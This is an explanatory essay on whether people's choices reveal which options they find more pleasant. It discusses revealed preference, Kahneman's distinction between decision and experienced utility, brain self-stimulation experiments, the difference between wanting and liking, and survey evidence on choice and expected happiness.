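# Does choosing something show that it is more pleasant? Revealed choice, pleasure and the "happy button"

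## The choice heuristic and the happy button

When someone at a buffet takes cake instead of fruit, a friend who sees it will usually conclude that she enjoys cake more. The friend is inferring a feeling from an action by using the choice heuristic, the rule of thumb that the option a person picks, or would pick, is the more pleasant one for that person. People rely on it when they buy presents, cook for guests or decide what to feed a cat, and they have little other evidence of what a cat enjoys.

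Economists have a related but more cautious idea called revealed preference. It is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices alone, with no claim about what the chooser feels. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept that meaning. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) recounts how later economists used the word for the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which they inferred from choices and then used to explain choices. The paper calls this weight decision utility and distinguishes it from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while someone lives through it. Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. The first was that nobody can observe or measure it. The second, a more formal version of the choice heuristic, was that nobody needs to,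 because a rational person who wants good experiences will already be choosing the options that bring them.

Kahneman and colleagues challenge the choice heuristic with the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him an electric shock, and he gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, even though one of them hurts him. The case is pathological, but it is enough to show that decision utility and experienced utility are different things.

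### A button, a wire and a count

In an extreme form of the choice heuristic, a researcher gives the subject a button that sends current into the brain, and infers how strong the pleasure is from how hard the subject works to press it. James Olds and Peter Milner first used this procedure on rats in the 1950s. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the apparatus in detail.

The experimenter screws a small plastic carrier to the rat's skull. Two silver wires, each a hundredth of an inch thick, run from the carrier deep into the brain. They are insulated except at the tips, so the current excites only nearby cells. The rat then goes into a box with a pedal. Stepping on the pedal turns on a weak alternating current of 5 to 100 microamperes for at most half a second. To get another pulse, the rat has to let go and press again. Only the rat switches the current on, and it gets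 no other reward for pressing.

The experimenter compares the number of presses with the number for a dead pedal, which delivers no current. In Olds's box, a rat pressed a dead pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The first-hour count was higher because the rat stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out of the only opening. If the current reached a rewarding site, the rat pressed 200 times or more even in the first hour. If the current reached a punishing site, the rat pressed two or three times in the whole experiment.

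So far the procedure only records behaviour, but the count of presses can also serve as a scale of strength. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1970) graded brain sites by pressing rate, from one press every ten seconds where the effect was "mild" to more than two presses every second where it was "very intense". A happy-button measurement ranks brain stimulation by how much a subject presses, works or pays for it, and treats that ranking as a ranking of pleasure. Anyone who reads Olds's grades as degrees of pleasure is making this kind of measurement.

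The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, repeated the procedure with a handful of patients, giving them buttons that stimulated their brains through electrodes. One patient pressed the button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session, according to Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge's Scientific American article *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Scott Alexander's essay *Are wireheads happy?* describes, and then doubts, the popular inference that people with such electrodes must be enjoying themselves, because the current goes straight into the brain's reward centre, they get upset when it stops, and they will do anything to get it back.

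This inference makes two claims that need different support. The first is that the pressing rate tracks reinforcement, the tendency of an outcome to make an animal repeat whatever brought it about. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* (1965), a review from the University of Michigan, where Olds worked, calls the rate a "relatively satisfactory measure" of the reinforcing properties of the stimulus. That is a claim about behaviour. The term brain stimulation reward also refers to behaviour, since it names the effect of stimulation that makes an animal or person work to receive it again. The second claim is that whatever reinforces more strongly also feels better. Counting presses cannot establish this, and in practice it is the choice heuristic that provides it. Even if both claims are true, the count only shows which outcome is more pleasant, and twenty times as many presses would not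 have to mean twenty times as much pleasure.

### Five things that "preference" runs together

These inferences look so natural partly because the word "preference" can refer to either choosing or enjoying. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses of the word. When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys it more. When a politician prefers one policy to another, she judges it better, whether or not she enjoys it more. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is only asking which one she is choosing. Racial "preferences" in hiring favour some applicants over others, regardless of what anyone enjoys or judges better.

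The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about his discipline in *Rational Fools* (1977). In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen adds that a person with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

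For questions about pleasure, it is more useful to distinguish five things: the act of choosing, considered desire, wanting, predicted pleasure and liking. An invented example helps to keep them apart. Martin is watching football with a large bowl of crisps beside him. If asked, he sincerely rates the crisps five out of ten, but he keeps eating them.

The act of choosing is the easiest of the five to observe. Martin's hand goes to the bowl forty times during the match, and an observer could write down forty choices of a crisp over no crisp. But Hausman's definition of a choice ranking requires a person to know that she faces a choice, and it is doubtful whether Martin, with his eyes on the screen, knows this when he reaches for his thirtieth crisp.

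His considered desire, a wish based on what he believes about an outcome and how he values it, is instead to stop eating. At half-time he says he would rather stop because dinner is in an hour. Hausman holds that a ranking which includes everything a person thinks relevant will determine the choice, unless the person blunders in carrying it out. On this view, either Martin blunders every few minutes or he does not rank stopping above eating. Neither possibility shows how the crisps taste to him, and dinner would give him the same reason to stop if they were delicious.

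Wanting, in the technical sense, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, also called incentive salience. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, put the word in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary conscious wanting, which has an explicit target that the person remembers or imagines. "Wanting" can arise without awareness, and a cue can trigger it in someone who felt no urge a moment earlier. In Martin's case the cue would be the bowl of crisps. If a friend carried it to the kitchen and Martin forgot about crisps, while his opinion of their taste and his plans for dinner did not change, it would seem that the sight of the bowl had caused his urge to eat them.

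Eating a so-so crisp might also be habit. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) proposes that liking and wanting are normally very closely related, as two aspects of how one reward system controls behaviour. For example, if a person has an even chance of getting fruit juice worth 1, the offer is worth 0.5 to him beforehand, and the juice is worth 1 when it arrives. On that account, people should only moderately want a crisp they find so-so. But the proposal makes an exception for overlearned behaviour, and reaching into a bowl is highly overlearned. So eating without much enjoyment does not by itself show that a separate "wanting" is at work. Showing that takes experiments that change either wanting or liking without changing the other. Berridge, who has done more than anyone to separate the two, agrees that they usually occur together in human life.

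Predicted pleasure is how good Martin expects the next crisp to be. If he expects a better one from the bottom of the bowl and gets another five, he has made an ordinary mistake. Berridge and Aldridge do not count such mistakes as irrational, however often people make them, because the chooser still pursues what he expects to like. They call a choice irrational only when decision utility exceeds predicted utility, meaning that someone pursues a thing more strongly than his expectation of liking it would warrant. Martin would be irrational in this sense if he expected a five but pursued it as strongly as he would a nine.

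Liking is the pleasure reaction when the crisp is in Martin's mouth. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes it as an objective process that underlies subjective pleasure and that researchers can look for in facial expressions. They write "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction measured from outside, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) explains that the marks distinguish a more precise quantity from the vaguer everyday word and from what people say when asked. Martin's "five out of ten" is therefore evidence about his liking, not the liking itself, though it is hard to think of a more direct kind of evidence for conscious enjoyment.

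Martin's case, as it stands, does not refute the choice heuristic. A mediocre crisp may still be slightly more pleasant than no crisp, in which case he picked the more pleasant option all forty times. The case is a stronger objection to measuring pleasure by counting choices. Suppose that Martin also had a bar of very good chocolate within reach, ate two squares, rated them nine, and had had enough. He would have chosen crisps forty times and chocolate twice. Someone who treated those counts as happy-button measurements would wrongly conclude that he found the crisps more pleasant than the chocolate, even though he may never have picked the less pleasant option at any moment.

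### What "pleasure" means

Pleasure here means an experience's feeling good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* uses the word just as broadly, to cover joy at good news, enjoyment of a passing fragrance and the background mood of a cheerful person who is not pleased about anything in particular. Pleasure is not a sensation in the way that saltiness is. Martin's fortieth crisp may taste as salty as his first but please him much less. Kahneman and colleagues note that the hedonic value of food normally falls to zero or below when someone keeps eating past satiation.

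They compare pleasure and distress to felt warmth and cold, which also come in degrees on either side of a neutral point. The comparison gives "more pleasant" a fairly clear meaning for a single moment. For anything longer, the phrase is ambiguous between more intense at its best moment and containing more pleasure in total. A brief delight may be more intense than a long, mild pleasure but contain less pleasure in total, and ranking experiences by button presses does not settle which of these is being measured. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an experience feel good, and some tie its pleasantness to the subject's wanting it to continue, which would connect pleasure much more closely to choice.

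Feeling good differs from being satisfied with one's life. A woman nursing her dying father may have few pleasant hours in a month and still judge, on reflection, that she is living as she should. Feeling good also differs from what is good for a person. A drug can feel wonderful and ruin someone, and many people would count knowledge or friendship as good for them beyond any pleasure they bring. Choice can therefore be a misleading guide to pleasure even when nobody has made a mistake, as when the woman chooses the less pleasant month for a reason.

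Measuring pleasure also does not presuppose that only pleasure matters, just as taking a patient's temperature does not presuppose that temperature is all there is to health. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern human action, and they confine their analysis to situations where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. The choice heuristic is a claim about what people feel, and whether it is true does not depend on what makes a life good.

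Choice may not be a reliable sign of pleasure when a button sends current straight into the brain, even if it is reliable in ordinary life, where people pick among foods, films and evenings out of a kind they have mostly tried before. Food affects the brain through taste and appetite, whereas an electrode bypasses both and might strengthen the urge to press the button without making anything feel better. Heath reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than a pleasurable response.

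## The argument from choice to pleasure, premise by premise

Bentham used choice to compare pleasures. By his rule, if a man is indifferent between a pleasure that comes from having money and one that does not, the two pleasures are equal. Because money comes in amounts, an observer can use the rule to put a figure on the second pleasure. If a man is indifferent between having five pounds and an evening of cards, the observer can value the evening at five pounds without asking him how it felt. But the rule only works if the man's indifference reflects how the two things feel to him, and Bentham did not treat it as possible for someone to choose the less pleasant of two things.

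In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth, who also took utility to be pleasure, imagined measuring it directly. In a passage that Kahneman and colleagues quote, he describes an ideal machine that continually registers how much pleasure a person feels and draws it as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line. The machine would work just as well on someone who never chose anything. An investigator could also have used it to test Bentham's rule by looking for people who regularly chose the evening with the smaller area.

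Nobody had the machine, and later economists dropped the claim about feeling without testing it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on three postulates. Economists still use only one of them, which requires choices to be consistent. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she does not buy B on another day when she could have afforded A. An economist can use purchases that meet such requirements to work out a ranking of baskets, which is called her revealed preference. A shopper who buys only what her doctor recommends can be consistent whether or not she enjoys any of it.

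Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson was a behaviourist. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, name him among the pioneers of behaviourism in economics, the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe how people behave. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects that label for the work on utility that Samuelson did as a doctoral student at Harvard. The dispute makes little difference to the inference from choice to pleasure, because even if Samuelson thought that preferences were real states of mind, preferring the doctor's basket is not the same as enjoying it.

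### What choice data are for

The most uncompromising recent defence of this approach is *The case for mindless economics* (2008), by the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They were answering colleagues who wanted physiological and psychological evidence to count for or against economic models. Some of these colleagues also wanted economists to assess welfare by "true utility" (what makes people happy) instead of "choice utility" (what governs their choices). On his blog, Noahpinion (2015), the economist Noah Smith quotes part of their reply, where they write that economic data can at best "reveal what the agent wants (or has chosen) in a ...". They give the example of a person's coefficient of risk aversion, a number for how strongly he avoids gambles, which they think can be identified only from his choices and not by physiological examination.

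A blog post on Econlib (2006) gives the example of someone who claims that a new study of the common cat disproves a theorem about prime numbers. We can dismiss the claim without reading the study, because cats and primes are different subjects. By the same reasoning, a psychologist who shows that people do not enjoy what they choose has not refuted a theory that is only about choice. The post's author finds this point sensible but thinks Gul and Pesendorfer take it too far.

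Because the theory of revealed preference makes no claim about enjoyment, findings about enjoyment cannot refute it. For the same reason, nobody can cite it as evidence about enjoyment, so the friend at the buffet needs a further argument to support the choice heuristic.

Dietrich and List reject Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction on other grounds. They argue that archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived, and that economists could likewise use choices as evidence about people's minds, along with verbal reports and physiological measurements where these help. This seems right, but the mental states that economists usually infer from choices are desires and beliefs. In Dietrich and List's example, Franz goes to Starbucks and leaves with a cappuccino. The economic explanation is that he wanted coffee and believed that Starbucks had some. This explanation doesn't depend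 on whether he enjoyed the cappuccino, and he may have wanted it only to stay awake.

Some economists do assume a link between choice and feeling when they move from explaining choices to judging policies. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira lists economists' reasons for deferring to people's choices, including that choices are a good proxy for subjective well-being and that they deserve respect for the sake of individual sovereignty. An economist who cares only about sovereignty doesn't have to claim anything about what people feel, but one who treats choice as a proxy for well-being is relying on something close to the choice heuristic and needs to defend it.

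### Two senses of "utility"

Scott Alexander's 2010 essay *Are wireheads happy?* shows how easily a writer can lose track of this distinction. Alexander wants to explain how people could work for brain stimulation without enjoying it, but he gives an example of the opposite from his own life. He tried to write a novel and found every second of the writing fun, but he never got past the second chapter because he could not make himself sit down and start.

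Alexander then paraphrases, from memory, the economist Steven Landsburg's argument that two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters. They say they would rather live somewhere else, but all of them could leave and none has. Alexander replies that motivation and enjoyment may differ. A man who works long hours to buy an iPhone, and has no time left for his family, may enjoy his family more but be more strongly motivated to work. If so, his behaviour does not show that what he says about his family is a lie.

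Alexander also claims that large parts of philosophy and economics depend on wanting and liking being the same thing, and here his argument goes wrong. He writes that whatever a person chooses has, by definition, higher utility for that person, so utility represents wanting and not liking. Since good utilitarians try to maximise utility, they would seem to be maximising the wrong thing.

A commenter called Benthamite objected that "utility" changes its meaning between these steps. In axiomatic utility theory, utilities are numbers that represent a person's preferences, provided that the preferences satisfy certain conditions. When ethicists discuss utilitarianism, they use "utility" to mean pleasure or good. Experiments that separate wanting from liking therefore count against only the view that the numbers representing a person's preferences also measure the pleasure that a hedonistic utilitarian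 wants to increase. Another commenter thought the objection unfair, because some utilitarians may themselves define utility by choice. But Alexander accepted it and wrote that in his mind he had been "definitely equivocating". He added that utilitarianism becomes a lot harder if preferences cannot determine what counts as utility in ethics.

The correction does not affect his doubts about whether people with electrodes are enjoying themselves, because those depend on experiments. It does show that we cannot infer enjoyment from choice by definition alone. If "higher utility" just means "chosen", then saying that an option had higher utility only repeats that someone chose it. Kahneman and colleagues can insist that the statement that decisions maximise utility "is not a tautology" because they mean experienced utility. In that sense the statement could be false, so it needs evidence.

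### Four premises

An observer who infers pleasure from a choice has to assume several things about the person who made it. The argument with those assumptions written out is as follows.

1. The person was free to choose and knew what the options were.
2. The person was choosing for pleasure.
3. The person predicted correctly which option would be more pleasant.
4. That prediction drove the action.

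Therefore the option that the person chose is the more pleasant one.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. People seldom spell them out because in many everyday cases all four are plausible. A child who knows both flavours, has no one to impress and points at the strawberry ice cream probably likes strawberry more. But any one of the premises can be false while the others are true, and an observer who sees only the choice usually cannot tell whether they all hold.

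The assumption that people choose freely and with knowledge fails when constraint or ignorance determines the choice. Landsburg's New Yorkers are a doubtful case of free choice. Nobody stops them from leaving, but a nurse whose job, lease and elderly mother are all in Queens cannot move away and keep everything else the same. She could dislike the city and still stay. The man with two toasters has no such constraint, but he lacks the knowledge that the argument assumes.

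People often choose for reasons other than pleasure. A guest may take the smaller slice because the host is watching, and a student may pick the harder course because it leads to a job. Neither is making a mistake, but an observer would be if he concluded that the guest likes small slices or that the student finds the harder course more fun. This mistake is easy to miss, because someone who takes a small slice out of politeness behaves just like someone who is not very hungry. Asking the guest might help, although politeness could affect the answer too.

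A person who aims at pleasure can also predict it wrongly. To describe how this happens, Kahneman and colleagues add several terms to their distinction between decision utility and experienced utility. The neuroscientist Peter Shizgal later applied this vocabulary to lever-pressing for brain stimulation. Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is. Predicted utility is how pleasant a person expects an experience to be. Remembered utility is how the person evaluates the experience afterwards, and it strongly influences choice because people learn from what they remember of their experiences. If the memory distorts how an experience felt, the next choice will follow the memory. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which most people chose to repeat the more painful of two trials.

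For the argument to work, the prediction only has to rank the options correctly by how pleasant they will be. Someone who overrates a beach holiday and a walking holiday by the same amount will be disappointed either way, but will still pick the more pleasant one. Unequal errors make the choice misleading only if they are large enough to reverse the order.

Finally, people may not act on a correct prediction of what they will enjoy. Alexander says that he can know with near certainty that he will be happier doing one thing and still do another. His examples of things that would make him happier include long walks, yoga and reading fiction. He does something else even though he is free, knows his options, would like to enjoy himself and has predicted correctly. Habit can cause this, and so can wanting in the technical sense.

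An economist might reply that getting off the sofa is itself unpleasant, so staying on it really was more pleasant for the next five minutes, even if the walk would have made for a better hour. That may well be true of some afternoons, and it shows that a comparison of pleasures needs to specify the period it covers. But to find out, someone would have to ask Alexander how unpleasant getting up was, or measure it in some other way. If the economist infers the unpleasantness only from the fact that Alexander stayed put, and does the same in every other case, no choice could count as evidence against the choice heuristic, and it would again be true by definition.

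When a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true. The polite guest, for example, may happen to prefer a small slice. The observer has lost a reason for believing this, though the choice may still make it somewhat more likely.

### Whether choosing the less pleasant option is a mistake

Whether someone who chooses the less pleasant option has chosen badly depends on whether pleasure is a relevant standard for judging the choice. Kahneman and colleagues treat that as a separate value judgment, though they add that the set of situations where pleasure is relevant is "certainly not empty". Daniel Read, who studies decision-making, later asked which situations belong in that set. He found the passage odd in a paper called *Back to Bentham?*, because for Bentham pleasure was always the standard.

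Read looked for episodes that could be ranked as better or worse by their total pleasure alone. He argued that such an episode would have to meet at least two conditions. First, the measure of pleasure must capture everything the person feels at each moment. Patients in one of Kahneman's studies rated their pain during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale could miss. Second, the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that one could insert it into any life without changing anything else. Read could not think of a real episode like that, and he thought painful colonoscopies were certainly not an example.

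He also doubted that pleasure is always what matters most. The Vincent van Gogh of legend struggled all his life for no reward. His days may have been less pleasant than those of unremarkable people, but he might still have preferred his life to theirs. Read provisionally concluded that the set may be empty or very small, except perhaps for comparisons between entire lives, which nobody yet knows how to measure. Hausman (2010) argues in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* that economists do better to measure welfare by the satisfaction of preferences than by pleasure, partly because the notion of happiness is so ambiguous.

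Most of these objections leave open which option was more pleasant, but Read's worry about comprehensive measurement concerns the evidence about pleasure itself. A patient might pick the more painful of two examinations because it frightens her less. She would have chosen the worse experience on a pain scale, but perhaps the better one on a scale that included fear. So anyone who uses ratings to show that someone didn't choose the more pleasant option has to check that the ratings cover everything the person felt.

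### What a choice leaves open even when every premise holds

Suppose a customer, Lucy, picks raspberry ice cream over lemon, and all four premises are true of her. The observer can conclude that she finds raspberry more pleasant, but not by how much. If she rates raspberry eight out of ten, she would pick it whether she rates lemon seven or one.

He could learn more by varying the price. If Lucy would pay up to a pound extra for raspberry, he has measured her preference in pounds. To convert that into an amount of pleasure, he would have to know how much pleasure a pound brings her, which is the step that Bentham's rule takes for granted. A richer customer who would also pay a pound extra may care less about the difference than Lucy, because she will hardly miss the pound.

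The choice also does not show that either flavour is pleasant. Someone who picks the gentler of two dentists has picked the more pleasant option only in the sense that it is less unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant with a standard demonstration in which a person puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of somewhat warmer water. Eventually both hands feel neither hot nor cold, even though the water temperatures differ. The neutral point is therefore a feature of the experience, and an observer cannot find it by looking at the two options or at which one somebody chose.

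The neutral point matters when experiences differ in length. In Kahneman and colleagues' theory, the total utility of an episode is a sum over its moments, much like the area under Edgeworth's curve. The moments may need rescaling before they are added, but neutral stays at zero, so adding pleasant moments never lowers the total and adding unpleasant ones never raises it. An observer who knows only that Lucy prefers A to B cannot tell whether making A last longer would benefit her. Letting her choose neither would help if having neither felt neutral. But waiting in an empty room with nothing to do can be unpleasant, and someone might accept a mildly unpleasant distraction to escape it.

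A more general limit concerns the set of options, or menu, from which someone chooses. According to Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. They write h(x|X) for a person's happiness when she picks x from the menu X. If she always picks what makes her happiest, and she takes candy when she could have had an apple, the observer learns that

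h(candy | {candy, apple}) > h(apple | {candy, apple}).

He learns nothing about h(apple | {apple}), her happiness with an apple when there is no candy in the house. If having candy around makes her feel unpleasantly tempted, h(apple | {apple}) could be the highest of the three values.

Letting her choose between a menu with the candy and one without it might not show which would make her happier, because she might feel humiliated and weak if she had to protect herself from her own appetite. She would then keep the candy every time, although she would have been happier if somebody else had taken it away without asking. Offering her more choices about menus would not help, because she minds having to make the decision herself.

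Kőszegi and Rabin take the point to an absurd extreme by imagining a person who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, but who chooses cake over death whenever she can. None of her choices would reveal what would make her happiest. Common sense rules such a person out, but Kőszegi and Rabin argue that this relies on an assumption about human psychology, because data about choices could not exclude her. They also think that such assumptions are often harmless, and they still regard revealed preference as a powerful tool for studying well-being.

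Their argument weakens some conclusions that people draw from the choice heuristic more than it weakens the heuristic itself. If the four premises hold, the candy is more pleasant than the apple would have been with the candy there to tempt her, but it does not follow that offering her candy made her afternoon more pleasant. Similarly, even if pressing a happy button felt better than leaving it alone, the subject might have been happier in a room without one.

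### How much one choice is worth as evidence

The observer rarely knows that all four premises hold, but he can still treat the choice as evidence. To decide how much it should change his mind, he needs to know how often the person would pick an option when it is more pleasant and how often she would pick it when it is not.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before seeing any choice, an observer thinks it equally likely that A is more pleasant than B and that it is not. He believes that the person would pick A 80 per cent of the time if A were more pleasant, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. She picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is more pleasant is now

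(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Suppose a person makes 200 such decisions. In 100 of them A is more pleasant, and she picks it 80 times. In the other 100 it is not, and she picks it 30 times. She therefore picks A 110 times, and it is the more pleasant option in 80 of those, or about 73 per cent. Seeing her choose A raises the probability that it is more pleasant from 50 to 73 per cent, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

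The 30 per cent stands for everything that could make her pick A when it is not the more pleasant option, such as a wish to be polite, a bad memory of B or a habit of reaching for A. If the habit were so strong that she picked A 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was more pleasant, the calculation would give 0.5, and the observer would have learnt nothing. So a high rate of choosing an option is informative only if the person would have chosen it less often had it been less pleasant.

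The observer's prior belief also matters. Suppose A is a visit to the dentist and B is an afternoon in the park, and he starts only 10 per cent confident that A is more pleasant. With the same two rates, seeing her choose the dentist raises his confidence to about 23 per cent. He should still think she would have enjoyed the park more and went to the dentist for another reason.

If the person picks A twice, and the two choices are independent apart from how pleasant A really is, the 73 per cent in the first example rises to about 88 per cent. If the same habit causes both choices, the second adds much less evidence, and hundreds more choices from that habit would add little.

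## Ordinary choices that miss the more pleasant option

The rates of 80 and 30 per cent were only an illustration, but there are real figures on a closely related question, how often people choose the option they expect to make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. The survey described pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and an otherwise similar job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only about six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

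On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. Expected happiness also predicted the Cornell students' choices better than anything else in the survey, accounting by itself for 38 per cent of the variation. Eleven other considerations, including health, family, social status and sense of purpose, together accounted for 21 per cent. Adding all eleven to expected happiness raised its figure only to 41 per cent.

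To check their method, the researchers included a choice where little except enjoyment could matter, between a free apple and a free orange to eat straight away. Among students who expected one fruit to make them happier than the other, only 5 per cent chose the one they expected to make them less happy.

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as sleep, friends or a shorter commute, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Choices also matched expected happiness less often in scenarios modelled on decisions that students had listed as the most important in their lives. In one of these, about whether to follow a passion or pursue a more practical career, 35 per cent of students chose the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion, and only 3 per cent did the opposite.

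Benjamin and colleagues' figures also show how much an observer could learn from a particular choice. The table leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Option chosen | Share of all students who expected to be happier with it | Share of those choosing it who expected to be happier with it |
|---|---|---|
| Orange over apple | 52% | 94% |
| More sleep over more pay | 53% | 97% |
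| More pay over more sleep | 47% | 67% |
| Passion over practical career | 62% | 90% |
| Practical career over passion | 38% | 50% |

A student who picks the job with more sleep almost certainly expects to be happier in it, while one who picks the practical career is as likely as not to expect less happiness from it. An observer learns more about expected happiness when someone turns down the better-paid or more prudent option, because money or prudence can't explain that choice.

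The choices behind these figures were hypothetical. A fifth of the Cornell students also admitted trying to make their answers consistent, which may have narrowed the gap between choice and expected happiness. But asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated it. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting more happiness from it was 7.4 percentage points instead of 10.8.

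The share of people who would always put happiness first is also lower than the 83 per cent. Some Denver patients chose between a career that would leave a legacy and an easier life with a good income, at three different levels of income. At any one level, about 12 per cent chose against their expected happiness, but 22 per cent of those who answered consistently did so at one or more levels. A person may choose the happier option only because they do not have to give up too much of something else for it.

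Some versions of the survey asked about satisfaction with life, and others about how happy the respondent would feel. In Denver, respondents chose the option they expected to leave them less satisfied with their lives 11 per cent of the time, and the option they expected to make them feel less happy 17 per cent of the time. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, found a similar difference when they surveyed 561 American medical students about their choice of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The trade-offs in the students' choices were closer to those implied by their ratings of life satisfaction than to those implied by felt happiness, even when the researchers added up felt happiness over time. But Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, in *Would you choose to be happy?*, found that people in the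 United Kingdom and the United States preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives, so the other two surveys are not enough to show that people care little about how they feel.

Questionnaire experiments in *Decision making* support the choice heuristic more directly, because they compared choices with how pleasant the options were. On a scale where 30 meant choosing at random and 50 meant always choosing the most pleasant option, participants scored 43.2. Another group, told to choose rationally, still scored 41.0.

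### The roach, the wattage and the smaller apple

Price can lead people to choose something other than what they expect to enjoy most, even when they are choosing sweets. In a study published in 1999 by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, students considered two pieces of chocolate. One was small, heart-shaped and worth 50 cents, and the other was two ounces, cockroach-shaped and worth $2. According to Business Insider's *'Mind addiction' could help explain why smart people aren't as happy*, 68 per cent chose the cockroach, but only 46 per cent predicted that they would feel better eating it.

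The 22-point gap suggests that at least one student in five would take the cockroach chocolate without expecting to enjoy it more. Nearly half expected to feel better eating the cockroach, so the gap does not mean that most students chose the chocolate they expected to enjoy less. The comparison also covers only predicted enjoyment, and the students who took the cockroach may have enjoyed it more than they expected.

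In *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues argue that people can be too "cold" when making decisions, giving more weight to economic value, numerical specifications and practical function than they do when predicting how an experience will feel. Hsee and Reid Hastie, quoted in Ghostweather's *Why Don't We Choose What Makes Us Happy?* (2006), describe a choice between two equally expensive audio systems, one with a higher wattage and the other with a richer sound. Most people chose the higher wattage, although they predicted that they would enjoy the richer sound more.

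If Hsee is right, the people in these examples are making a mistake. They want to enjoy the chocolate or the music, but a number distracts them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest instead that people care about things other than their own happiness. A student might want the more valuable chocolate because it is more valuable, or because he looks forward to showing his roommate a chocolate cockroach. Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that choosing against their own expected happiness would have been a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret it. Many said they were thinking of their family's happiness or their long-term career. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* asks whether scientists who call such choices mistakes are misinterpreting what people want. On either interpretation, an observer who saw only the choice would be wrong about which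 option some people expected to enjoy more.

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen describes a case where the chooser need not be making a mistake. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick, and she acts partly for that reason, she is acting from sympathy. If it does not make her feel personally worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she is acting from commitment. Sympathy is compatible with the choice heuristic, because helping may relieve the helper's own distress. But someone acting from commitment may choose an action that she believes will leave her worse off than another she could have taken, so her choice need not show which option she expected to be better for her.

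Sen illustrates the distinction with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. When asked, he says he would have taken the small apple, so the second boy asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's enjoyment pleased him more than a bigger apple would have, he lost nothing. His annoyance makes more sense if he would have chosen it out of commitment to good manners while still wanting the large one.

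Anyone who replies that guilt would have spoiled the large apple for him needs evidence other than the choice itself. The same is true of the claim that getting off the sofa is unpleasant.

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who splits a sum of money equally with someone else because she feels responsible for the outcome, although she would prefer a third party to give her all of it. Letting her choose whether to make the decision herself would not reveal this preference. She would still feel responsible for the result, so she would keep the decision and split the money.

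### Electric shocks as a way to pass the time

In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues published an experiment in which people seemed to choose pain over their own thoughts. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Fifty-five undergraduates tried a mild electric shock, and 76 per cent said they would pay to avoid having it again. Each then sat alone for 15 minutes, told to entertain themselves by thinking. They were free to give themselves the same shock by pressing a button, and 25 of them (45 per cent) did. Most of the 25 pressed once or twice, but one pressed 190 times.

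Wilson's explanation was that people find it difficult to entertain themselves with their thoughts on demand, and that a mild shock is less unpleasant than the effort. If so, the students who pressed the button chose the less unpleasant option, and the experiment is not a counterexample to the choice heuristic. It is also unclear how unpleasant the shocks were, because only 58 per cent of the students had rated them as unpleasant.

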